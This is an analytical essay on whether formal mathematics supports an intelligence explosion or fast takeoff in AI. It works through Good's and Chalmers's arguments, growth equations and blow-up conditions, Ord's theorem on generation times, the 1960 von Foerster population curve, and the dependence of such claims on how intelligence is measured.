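# Does formal theory support a fast takeoff or an intelligence explosion in machine intelligence?

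## What does the claim say, and what would count as formal support?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build better ones still, and advances that would otherwise have taken years arrive within months or less. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In a fast takeoff, machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or less. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have argued about these ideas for sixty years, mostly in prose, but some have used mathematics, from growth equations to the theory of computation. Whether the mathematics settles anything depends on exactly what the claim is and what kind of result would count as support for it.

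### Good's argument

The usual starting point is a short passage by the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the century was out, and he expected it to be the last invention people need make. His reasoning takes only a few lines. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

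1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. The machines it designs could do the same in their turn.
5. So "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

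Good did not write out line 4 in the passage, though he assumes in his abstract that ultraintelligent machines will design all later ones.

Line 3 does not follow from lines 1 and 2 alone, which make the machine a better designer than people but don't establish that it can design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). People built the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine lies within the range of what people can design. A better designer can go beyond that range, so the machine can design something better than itself. This works only if there are better designs beyond that range. Chalmers considers the possibility that intelligence has a ceiling at about the human level and finds it implausible. That seems fair, because it would be an odd coincidence if the ceiling sat just where human engineers stopped.

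### The missing premise

If lines 1 to 4 are true, there will be an endless sequence of machines, each better than its maker. This isn't enough for an explosion, because the premises don't specify how much better each machine is or how long it takes to produce.

An example mentioned in passing by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), illustrates this. The first machine has an ability of 1. Its successor adds 1/2, the next machine adds 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, each gain being half the one before. The running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375. Each gain covers half the remaining distance to 2, so the total never reaches 2. Good's premises can all be true of this sequence, in which every machine improves on its maker and there is no last machine. Yet, as Walsh observes, the system never more than doubles its intelligence.

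Chalmers, who defends the argument, gives a similar case in percentages: a 10 per cent improvement makes possible only a 5 per cent improvement in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Over infinitely many generations, the total gain is about 21 per cent. A steady 10 per cent gain per generation would instead give a hundredfold increase after 49 generations. The two cases differ only in whether they satisfy what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his numbered version of Good's reasoning, he uses it to support the premise that each machine will produce a successor better by at least a fixed margin. If that margin is a ratio, superintelligence follows by mathematical induction, and the dispute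 is then about whether the premise is true.

Shrinking gains do not always defeat the argument. If the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, their total eventually passes any number, though it takes more than 12,000 machines to pass 10. The objection that returns diminish is therefore weak unless the objector also says how fast they diminish.

Good's premises also don't specify the generation time, the time needed to go once round the loop. In the steady 10 per cent example, suppose that each machine takes twice as long to design as the one before, starting with one day. The forty-ninth generation would then take more than 700 billion years. Chalmers addresses this with an extra premise, that the later machines will run on much faster hardware than human brains.

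Walsh also objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it, and he considers this one of the strongest objections. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but the improved recognisers had done nothing for deep learning. That example is now poor evidence, because Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The distinction still has some force, but less against Good, whose definition gives the machine superhuman skill at design from the outset, than against anyone who infers that skill from success at other tasks.

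### Feedback, diminishing returns and the shapes of growth

A feedback loop alone is no reason to expect an intelligence explosion. A loop exists wherever a system's output today becomes an input to it tomorrow. Savings earn interest, which then earns interest itself, and engineers use better chips to run better tools for designing chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have such loops and that AI has had them for a long time.

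Diminishing returns work against the feedback loop. The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy catches go early and each later one takes longer. Thorstad (2024) illustrates this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* with drug development, where a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Whether a process with a feedback loop speeds up, holds steady or dies away depends on which of the two forces is stronger. The table shows how differently an ability that starts at 1 can develop under five rules.

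| Year | Levelling off | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, here by 2, so its percentage rate never changes. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate rises without limit; in the table the yearly factor goes from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16. These values become enormous but remain finite in every year.

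Singular growth passes every finite level before some fixed date. The last column follows a schedule that Chalmers quotes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, in which the speed of computers doubles after two years, again after one year, then after six months, then three. The waiting times add up to four years, and infinitely many doublings fit inside them. This is Walsh's halving series over again. Applied to the size of the gains, it keeps ability below a ceiling for ever; applied to the time between gains, it sends ability to infinity in year 4. (What makes a growth equation behave in this way comes down, in the simplest case, to a single exponent.)

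The singular column is the slowest of the five in its first year, and by year 3 it has only caught up with the linear one. An observer with a few early readings could tell very little about which column they came from.

Plain exponential growth can also produce a fast takeoff. An ability that doubles every month grows more than a thousandfold in ten months. With a doubling every two years, as Thorstad notes, the same growth takes twenty years. How fast a process runs is separate from whether it accelerates, but the two are often confused in arguments about takeoff.

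### Three claims under one name

The weakest claim that people call an intelligence explosion is that AI speeds up AI research. This could be true without runaway progress. If AI tools halved the time that every research project takes, and did nothing more, the field would move twice as fast as before and stay at that pace.

A stronger claim is that the speed-up sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the case in which AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power. The condition matters in practice because AI companies hire more researchers and buy more chips every year, and this may explain any acceleration observed over the same period.

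The strongest claim is that capability grows past every finite level by a fixed date. Self-sustaining acceleration does not guarantee this. Suppose a system improves by 10 per cent in one year, 15 per cent in the next, then 17.5, then 18.75, approaching 20. Its growth accelerates forever but never outpaces an ordinary exponential of 20 per cent a year, so its capability is still finite at any date. The acceleration may also stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect some episodes to be "growth spurts", in which AI improves the parts of the work that it handles well until the remaining parts limit further progress.

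Two papers dated September 2026 use the phrase "intelligence explosion" for different items on this list. Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues, economists working with the evaluation organisation METR, mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If AI systems made twenty years of progress in six months and then levelled off for good, that would be an intelligence explosion under the first definition but not the second. The two groups can use different definitions without disagreeing about any facts, and Chan and colleagues cite the other paper with approval.

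Older definitions are no more consistent. Chalmers distinguishes a strict sense of "singularity", in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, from the moderate sense he prefers, which requires only Good's recursive mechanism. Muehlhauser (2012), replying to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Walsh considers exponential growth enough, but in the models of Cunningham and colleagues, exponential growth occurs only on the boundary between fizzling out and accelerating. A critic can therefore refute one author's version of the claim without refuting another's. From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the meaning Chan and colleagues give it, and "singular growth" means growth to infinity in finite time.

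### Four kinds of formal support

A theorem follows from its axioms by logic alone, so no experiment could overturn the theorem that Walsh's halving gains never add up to more than 2. But this is a theorem about numbers, and it applies to machines only if the gains of real machines halve, which mathematics cannot establish. Chalmers's induction is also valid, but its conclusion depends on the proportionality thesis, which mathematics cannot establish either. Deriving an intelligence explosion, or its absence, from axioms that everyone accepted as true of actual AI systems would settle the question. If the axioms are open to dispute, the theorem can still show exactly what someone who rejects the conclusion has to deny.

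An empirical law is a regularity that many measurements have borne out. The one mentioned most often in this debate is Moore's law, on which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Such a law can justify a forecast within the range where people have tested it, and perhaps somewhat beyond, but it can fail badly further out. Thorstad recalls a model of world population that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960, in which growth, if it continued, would make the population infinite by 2026. Population rose steeply from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but Thorstad cites more recent forecasts that it will level off at around 11 billion.

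Moore's law has a different weakness. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the doubling continued because the industry put vastly more labour and money into it. So a law may hold for decades only because investment keeps rising. For an intelligence explosion, the part of the curve that matters also begins where machines take over the research from people, and a law fitted to human-led research has not been tested there.

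A model's results describe what would happen if its assumptions were true. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, the outcome depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. Here the elasticity is the percentage rise in the yearly amount of new improvement when algorithms become one per cent better, counting every way in which better algorithms help researchers or machines find further improvements. If it is above one, progress accelerates by itself. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is below one, growth fades. The model cannot establish which case holds in the world, but it identifies what to measure, so a dispute about whether explosions are plausible becomes one about the size of this elasticity.

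Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. A single coherent model in which machines do all the research and progress still fades is enough to show, without any measurement, that the word was too strong. Cunningham and colleagues object directly to Good that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or something else in the loop becomes a bottleneck. But a modeller can also write down assumptions under which growth explodes. The existence of either model shows only that the outcome is consistent with those assumptions.

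An impossibility result proves that nothing of a certain kind can exist. The best-known example in computing is that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Walsh appeals to such results when he says that no amount of growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable. An impossibility result can rule out singular growth. Chalmers grants that if energy is finite, speed and intelligence cannot increase without end.

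An impossibility result is much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff, because human researchers are subject to the same limits and a machine might far surpass them before it reached one. To rule out a takeoff, a proof has to show that a limit falls between human ability and the level that the claim mentions. Walsh concedes that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to any such limit, but he adds that there is little reason to think the limits are far above it either.

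## When does a growth equation run to infinity in finite time?

The standard tool for modelling a feedback loop is a differential equation, which ties the speed at which something changes to its present size. Let A stand for the ability of an AI system and dA/dt for the speed at which A rises. The simplest equation in which abler systems make faster progress is

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the pace, and the power p, the growth exponent, determines how much progress speeds up when ability doubles. Doubling ability doubles the speed if p = 1, quadruples it if p = 2, and multiplies it by only about 1.4 if p = 1/2. Economists derive p from the returns to research effort, and in this equation it is the same as the elasticity in the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues.

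### One exponent, three kinds of growth

Moving the A terms to one side and integrating gives, for any p other than 1,

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

where A₀ is the ability at the start. If p is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily and, for p between 0 and 1, A grows as a power of time: in the long run like t² when p = 1/2, and like t¹⁰ when p = 0.9. The percentage growth rate falls all the while. If p is exactly 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential, A₀e^(kt).

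If p is above 1, then 1−p is negative, and the right-hand side shrinks as time passes. It reaches zero at

t* = 1 / ((p−1)kA₀^(p−1))

A negative power of A can reach zero only if A goes to infinity, so growth is singular and A becomes infinite at t*. The singular column in the earlier table of five growth rules uses p = 2, k = 1/4 and a starting value of 1, which puts t* at year 4.

Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, but the closer the exponent is to 1, the later the singularity comes. Hans Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) shows that if k and A₀ are both 1, an exponent of 1 + 1/n puts the singularity at time n. An exponent of 1.01 therefore sends A to infinity at time 100. By time 10, A has grown about 38,000-fold, compared with 22,000-fold for an exponent of 1 and 14,000-fold for 0.99. With rough measurements, it would be hard to tell these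 three curves apart, though only the curve for 1.01 reaches infinity in finite time.

### The blow-up condition

Nothing obliges progress to follow a power of A. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore starts from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that turns present ability into speed of progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, then adds up how long the climb takes. At ability A the speed is f(A), so a small further gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The whole climb from A₀ to infinity takes

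t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

As long as f stays positive as A rises, A reaches infinity in finite time exactly when this integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral is finite exactly when p is above 1, which agrees with the solution above.

So when dA/dt is a power of A, growth that outruns every exponential always ends in a singularity. Under other rules, A can outrun every exponential and still be finite at all times. For example, suppose dA/dt = A log A, with the natural logarithm and a starting value above 1, and let B = log A. Since dB/dt is (dA/dt)/A, the equation becomes dB/dt = B, so B grows exponentially and A, which is e^B, grows as the exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2, A is 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and about 27 quadrillion at time 4. But A never becomes infinite in finite time, because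 the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which has no upper limit.

The border between the two kinds of growth is very fine. The table gives some cases on either side of it, leaving out constants.

| dA/dt | A grows like | Infinite by a fixed date t*? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | exponential of an exponential | No |
| A log A · log log A | exponential taken three times | No |
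| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t*−t)) | Yes |
| A^1.01 | 1/(t*−t)^100 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t*−t) | Yes |

Multiplying the growth rate by a further nested logarithm adds one more layer of exponentials to the solution, which still stays finite at every finite time. The solution runs to infinity in finite time if the last logarithm is raised to any power above 1.

### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Equations of this kind are forty years old. Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the theory of machine learning, wrote one down for a world in which machines join the scientists who make computers cheaper. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, has two quantities feed each other. One is c, the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. The other is x, the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending at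 a rate R adds machines:

dc/dt = Rx

The community, in turn, raises x at a percentage rate proportional to its size, with the constant a chosen so that the human community alone halves the cost of computing every four years:

d(log x)/dt = ac

Together these give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so the growth exponent is 2 and c reaches infinity in finite time for any positive spending. Solomonoff put that time at 4.6 years if a year's spending, at starting prices, buys machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

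Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, though he thought hundredfold growth of the community within 11 years was very likely. Ord's simpler version of the model gives the four-year schedule of ever faster doublings that Chalmers quotes from Yudkowsky.

The weak point is the second equation, which assumes that a community of fixed size can keep halving the cost of computing forever. The falling productivity of semiconductor research contradicts this. But the model still runs to infinity if the size of the community needed to keep up the four-year halving grows as a power of x below one. At a power of one, growth is exponential. Diminishing returns therefore have to be steep to remove the singularity from Solomonoff's model, as long as the spending continues.

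In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) lets W be the world's stock of knowledge and V the speed of computers. He assumes at first that each added piece of knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor, so that V = e^W. Speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, if people add knowledge at a steady rate, but it reaches infinity in finite time if computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed.

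Moravec regarded V = e^W as too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it to see when the singularity would disappear. Even V = W² still produced one, and growth fell back to an exponential only at V = W. He was surprised to find the threshold in a region he had expected to be well behaved. He guessed that growth just short of a singularity must be too fast for any computer to calculate, but his 2003 equations showed that growth just below the threshold is double exponential, which can be evaluated on a calculator.

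Ord reports that in a 2003 exchange with Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil called A log A more plausible than a power above 1 because it avoids the infinity. Kurzweil argued that a finite world cannot hold infinite knowledge, and he believed that long-run data on computing already showed a double exponential. The finite-world argument doesn't favour A log A, though, because a finite world would stop that growth too. The example that starts from 2 passes the number of atoms in the observable universe before time 6.

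A better reason to take A log A seriously is that AI researchers may learn a little from one another. If A is the number of researchers, and this learning makes each one's contribution grow with the logarithm of A, their total contribution is A log A. Ord finds this plausible, but adds that any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily push growth out of this narrow range.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

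The best-known equation in the literature, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), sets the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equal to "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort one unit of improvement requires. The equation does not specify a growth rule.

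Bostrom's equation is dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. Once the system does nearly all the work of improving itself, O is proportional to I, and the pattern of growth depends on R. If R is constant, growth is exponential. If R rises in proportion to I, growth is linear. If R falls as 1/I, dI/dt is proportional to I², and I reaches infinity in finite time. In general, if R varies as I^q, the growth exponent is 1 − q.

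The equation by itself fits any history of progress, because R can always be set to the effort divided by the rate of improvement. It would fit a stall in AI progress next year with a high value for recalcitrance, or a takeoff with a low one. The equation predicts something only when R can be found without using the progress it is meant to explain. One way is to count the research hours behind past improvements and show that the count follows a rule that holds outside the sample.

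Even with good data, whether recalcitrance rises or falls can depend on the unit of improvement. With a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. Recalcitrance therefore rose eighteenfold if the unit is one doubling, but fell by a factor of more than 100,000 if the unit is one extra transistor. Bostrom mentions Moore's law as a possible case of falling recalcitrance, and notes that the industry was putting in ever more resources. Both observations are correct, but the equation doesn't determine which matters for intelligence, because nobody has defined a unit of intelligence.

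The equation has some use in organizing the argument, because it separates the amount of effort from how much progress that effort produces. Informal arguments for an explosion often conflate the two.

### Loops that take time

Every equation so far assumes that an improvement feeds back immediately, but real feedback loops have delays. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the room, so the howl rises in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough to ignore. In AI research, a step such as training a new model can take months, and Ord shows that these delays change whether growth reaches infinity in finite time.

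He numbers the trips round the loop. The generation time T_n is how long trip n takes, and ΔA_n is what it adds to ability. His theorem is that A runs to infinity by a fixed date if and only if

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite number, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

Ord calls the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition and the requirement on times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite stretch.

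If the generation times add up to infinity, then by any given date the system has been round the loop only finitely many times. Each trip adds a finite amount, so ability on that date is finite. If the gains add up to a finite number, as in Walsh's halving series, ability stays under a ceiling even after infinitely many trips. So both conditions are necessary. They are also sufficient together. Because the gains add up to infinity, for any level of ability some trip takes the system past it, and because the generation times have a finite total, that trip finishes before a fixed date that is the same for every level.

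If every trip takes equally long, no growth rule can produce a singularity. A gain of A² per trip produces a double exponential, although the same rule would produce a singularity in a differential equation. A gain of e^A per trip produces a tower of exponentials that grows by one level with each trip but is still finite on every date. Super-exponential growth without a singularity, which was confined to a narrow range between A and A^1.01 in the continuous equations, becomes the normal result whenever gains rise faster than in proportion to ability.

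Ord gives two examples to show how independent the conditions are. In the first, each trip multiplies A by 2^A, and the generation time shrinks as 1/n. This loop has no singularity, because the generation times add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. No amount of growth per trip makes up for generation times that fall this slowly. In the second, each trip adds only 1/n to A, but the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. This loop has a singularity, because the generation times add up to a finite number while A still grows without limit.

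If the first trip around each loop takes one year, the loop with colossal gains, starting from 1, reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and soon after its second year it reaches a number with more than 600 digits. The loop with dwindling gains has its singularity after about 100.6 years. Starting from 0, it needs some 64 years to reach 100, and it passes 1,000 less than two days before the singularity. To anyone alive at the time, the loop with colossal gains would be the explosive one, even though it has no singularity. The theorem fully settles whether growth is singular, but it is almost no help in judging whether a takeoff would be fast.

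Only the generation time, which is how long one trip takes, can show whether a singularity is possible. People often describe acceleration by the doubling time instead, which combines the length of a trip with how much it adds. If ability grows doubly exponentially in trips of equal length, the doubling time falls towards zero, but there is no singularity because the trips don't get shorter. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

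### When generation time has a floor

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI development take decades, such as designing the successor to today's chip-printing machines, while designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research, so Ord expects the gains from such quick loops to run out unless the rest improves too.

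The theorem does not establish that each trip around the loop takes some minimum time. That is an engineering judgement. It is still a strong reason to doubt singular growth, because any minimum above zero, even a millionth of a second, makes the Zeno condition fail. But a minimum that small offers little reassurance, since a loop that ran a million times a second could still do a great deal in a very short time.

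If the generation time has a minimum and each trip around the loop brings the same percentage gain, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. At first, human researchers drive progress, and ability grows exponentially at the human pace. As machines take over, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, ability nears some ceiling and levels off.

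A floor on the time each trip takes removes the singularity but can still allow a very fast takeoff. Suppose that each trip improves ability by 50 per cent, that the first takes a year, and that each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With no floor, the times add up to ten years, at which point ability is infinite. With a floor of one month, the loop reaches the floor after a little over nine years and 24 trips, when ability is about 17,000 times its starting level. From then on ability grows 130-fold a year, compared with 50 per cent in the first year. By the end of year 10, it is about 650,000 times its starting level.

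### What a finite record can reveal

Ord argues that the growth rate of AI ability could keep rising without ability becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose measurements over several years showed the rate rising from 10 per cent a month to 20 and then 30. Under the power equation, this would imply an exponent above 1 and therefore a singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, ability would grow as e^(0.05t²), which eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date.

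His general claim is that returns observed over a finite period cannot reveal a singularity, because the blow-up condition depends on the whole of f, from the starting level to infinity. Suppose the rate of progress is A² until ability has grown a millionfold, and a million times A after that. Every measurement up to that point would show an exponent of 2, as in the singular case, but growth would then become exponential, though very fast. Growth could also look exponential for as long as anyone measures it and become singular afterwards. A finite record cannot settle the conditions on generation times and gains either, since later generations can make up for a slow stretch.

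Ord still treats a measured elasticity above one over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below one as limited evidence against. He also suggests tracking how the elasticity changes, and how far and how fast the generation time can fall. When the elasticity is close to one, small measurement errors can change the answer, as with the exponents 0.99 and 1.01.

The claim is correct, but part of it applies to any extrapolation, since no finite record can show that exponential growth will continue forever either. Almost nobody expects literal infinity, so it is more useful to ask how f behaves between human ability and a level far above it. In the example just given, the two curves separate only after a millionfold rise. A measured exponent of 2 that lasted through that range would be excellent evidence of a fast takeoff but no evidence about a singularity. In practice,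 such measurements are limited because they come from below that range, from the years when people still did much of the research.

### A curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

A well-documented quantity, the number of people in the world, once followed a singular equation closely for centuries. The equation is the one behind the 1960 population model that Thorstad recalls, by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population can be better at keeping its members alive. They let the percentage growth rate rise with the population N:

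dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

and fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The fitted k was 0.99, so the growth exponent was almost exactly 2. The decimal in 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, and the authors named Friday the 13th, which was von Foerster's birthday. Their own margin of error was five and a half years either way. TIME, in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity and used it to get attention for the dangers of population growth.

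In this equation, each doubling takes about half of the time left before the value becomes infinite, as in Ord's version of Solomonoff's model. The equation's typical error against the 24 estimates was 7 per cent. Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the figures available in his day, according to the paper.

The curve remained fairly accurate for decades after publication. Nautilus's *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that the economist Javier Birchenall found it consistently more accurate than conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. The formula gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when the actual population was 4 billion. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms puts the population still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the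 predicted date, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it below the curve from about 1993. The gap then widened quickly. The formula gives 27 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion.

The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). So the feedback in the equation, in which more people means faster growth, stopped working within a few years of the equation's publication. The total population stayed near the curve for another thirty years because it had started above it. By 1993 the equation required growth of 3 per cent a year, but the real rate had been falling for decades. A quantity's growth rate therefore gives an earlier warning than its level that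 it has left a singular path.

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, in News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*, attributes the acceleration mainly to falling mortality, above all among children. The feedback stopped because, once few children died, further falls in mortality could add little to growth, and biology limits how many children each woman can have. Birth rates then fell as well. A child also needs well over a decade to become a parent, so each cycle of the feedback has a minimum length. By Ord's theorem, the population could therefore never have become infinite by a fixed date, however well the continuous equation fitted.

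The date was also less certain than the fit suggested. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve by hand, and a singularity around 2100 with a somewhat different exponent also matches the data reasonably well. Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of one period for a permanent law. He adds that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends since the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

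Singular equations can still be useful. Ediev considers the agreement with the data from 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century extraordinary, and someone who rejected the curve in 1960 because populations cannot be infinite would have made worse forecasts for the next thirty years than someone who used it. The equation described a real feedback for as long as there were child deaths left to prevent, but no one could have told from the 24 data points how long that would be.

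## Is intelligence a quantity that a growth law could govern?

Von Foerster's curve plotted population, which can be counted. In the growth equations for AI, A stands for ability or intelligence, which has no agreed unit. As the transistor example showed, the choice of unit can decide whether progress seems to be getting harder or easier. This problem first appears in the most careful statement of Good's argument.

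### From AI to AI++

Chalmers calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

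Each premise applies only "absent defeaters". Defeaters are disasters, disinclination, active prevention or anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows for a much slower process than a fast takeoff. Chalmers does think "within years" would be reasonable for the last step.

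He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people could eventually emulate, and that engineers should be able to match what evolution did without foresight. For the second, he argues that most ways of building AI are extendible. Engineers who reach human level with a learning algorithm can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. (Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence too, but better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies.)

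The third premise is Good's explosion. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its maker, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. The key claim is that if a machine is significantly more intelligent than its maker, it can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its maker can create. Since AI₀ created AI₁, AI₁ can create something at least δ more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and enough steps of δ reach AI++. The key claim rests on the proportionality thesis, that design capacity rises in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only within one family of designs, and only for a hundred steps if that is enough to reach superintelligence.

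Chalmers's paper defines AI, AI+ and AI++ only by comparing amounts of intelligence, although the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET about a talk on this argument, complained that Chalmers refused to define them. AI++ is at least "as far beyond" the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Suppose that a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human 100. If "as far beyond" refers to differences, AI++ begins at 199. If it refers to ratios, AI++ begins at 10,000. Machines that start from 100 and improve by 10 per cent per generation reach 199 in 8 generations and 10,000 in 49.

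### The same machines on different scales

The proportionality thesis also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Suppose every machine can design one 10 per cent better than itself. A machine of ability 100 can then design one of ability 110, and a machine of ability 200 can design one of ability 220. Doubling ability doubles design capacity, so the thesis holds exactly.

The same machines can also be scored by the logarithm (to base 10) of the old number. The more capable machine then scores 2.301 instead of 2, a rise of 15.1 per cent, while the best design within reach goes from 2.041 to 2.342, a rise of only 14.7 per cent, so the thesis is false on this scale. The induction still works if δ is a difference, because each machine scores 0.041 more than its maker. If the logarithm is taken a second time, that margin shrinks with every generation and the induction fails too. Yet the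 forty-ninth machine can do the same things whichever of the three scales is used.

Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He answers that only measures close to our intuitive idea of intelligence should count. It isn't clear that intuition can identify those measures. Most people would rank a dog above a worm and a human above a dog, but few have a view on whether the second gap is twice the first. Chalmers's own evidence for the thesis already assumes a scale, because he calls the difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average human relatively small, and argues that it allowed Turing to invent the computer while the average human invented nothing of importance.

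The widely used Elo scale for rating chess players has the same problem. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Ord explains that an Elo score is essentially the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. The table shows an imaginary program that gains 100 points a year against an opponent who starts at the same rating and never improves. It ignores draws.

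| Year | Elo rating | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2,800 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 3,200 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 3,600 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the same games, progress is linear in the second column, exponential in the third and levelling off in the fourth. Ord mentions papers that contrast the merely linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, and points out that they could equally have called the chess progress exponential. He also doubts that any one scale is objectively the natural one.

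### What survives a change of scale

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of measure. Ord calls two measures similar when, if either grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one shows singular growth, passing every finite level before a fixed date, the other does too, with the same date. His conditions for a singularity, the blow-up condition for continuous growth and the pair of conditions for loops that take time, give the same result on either scale.

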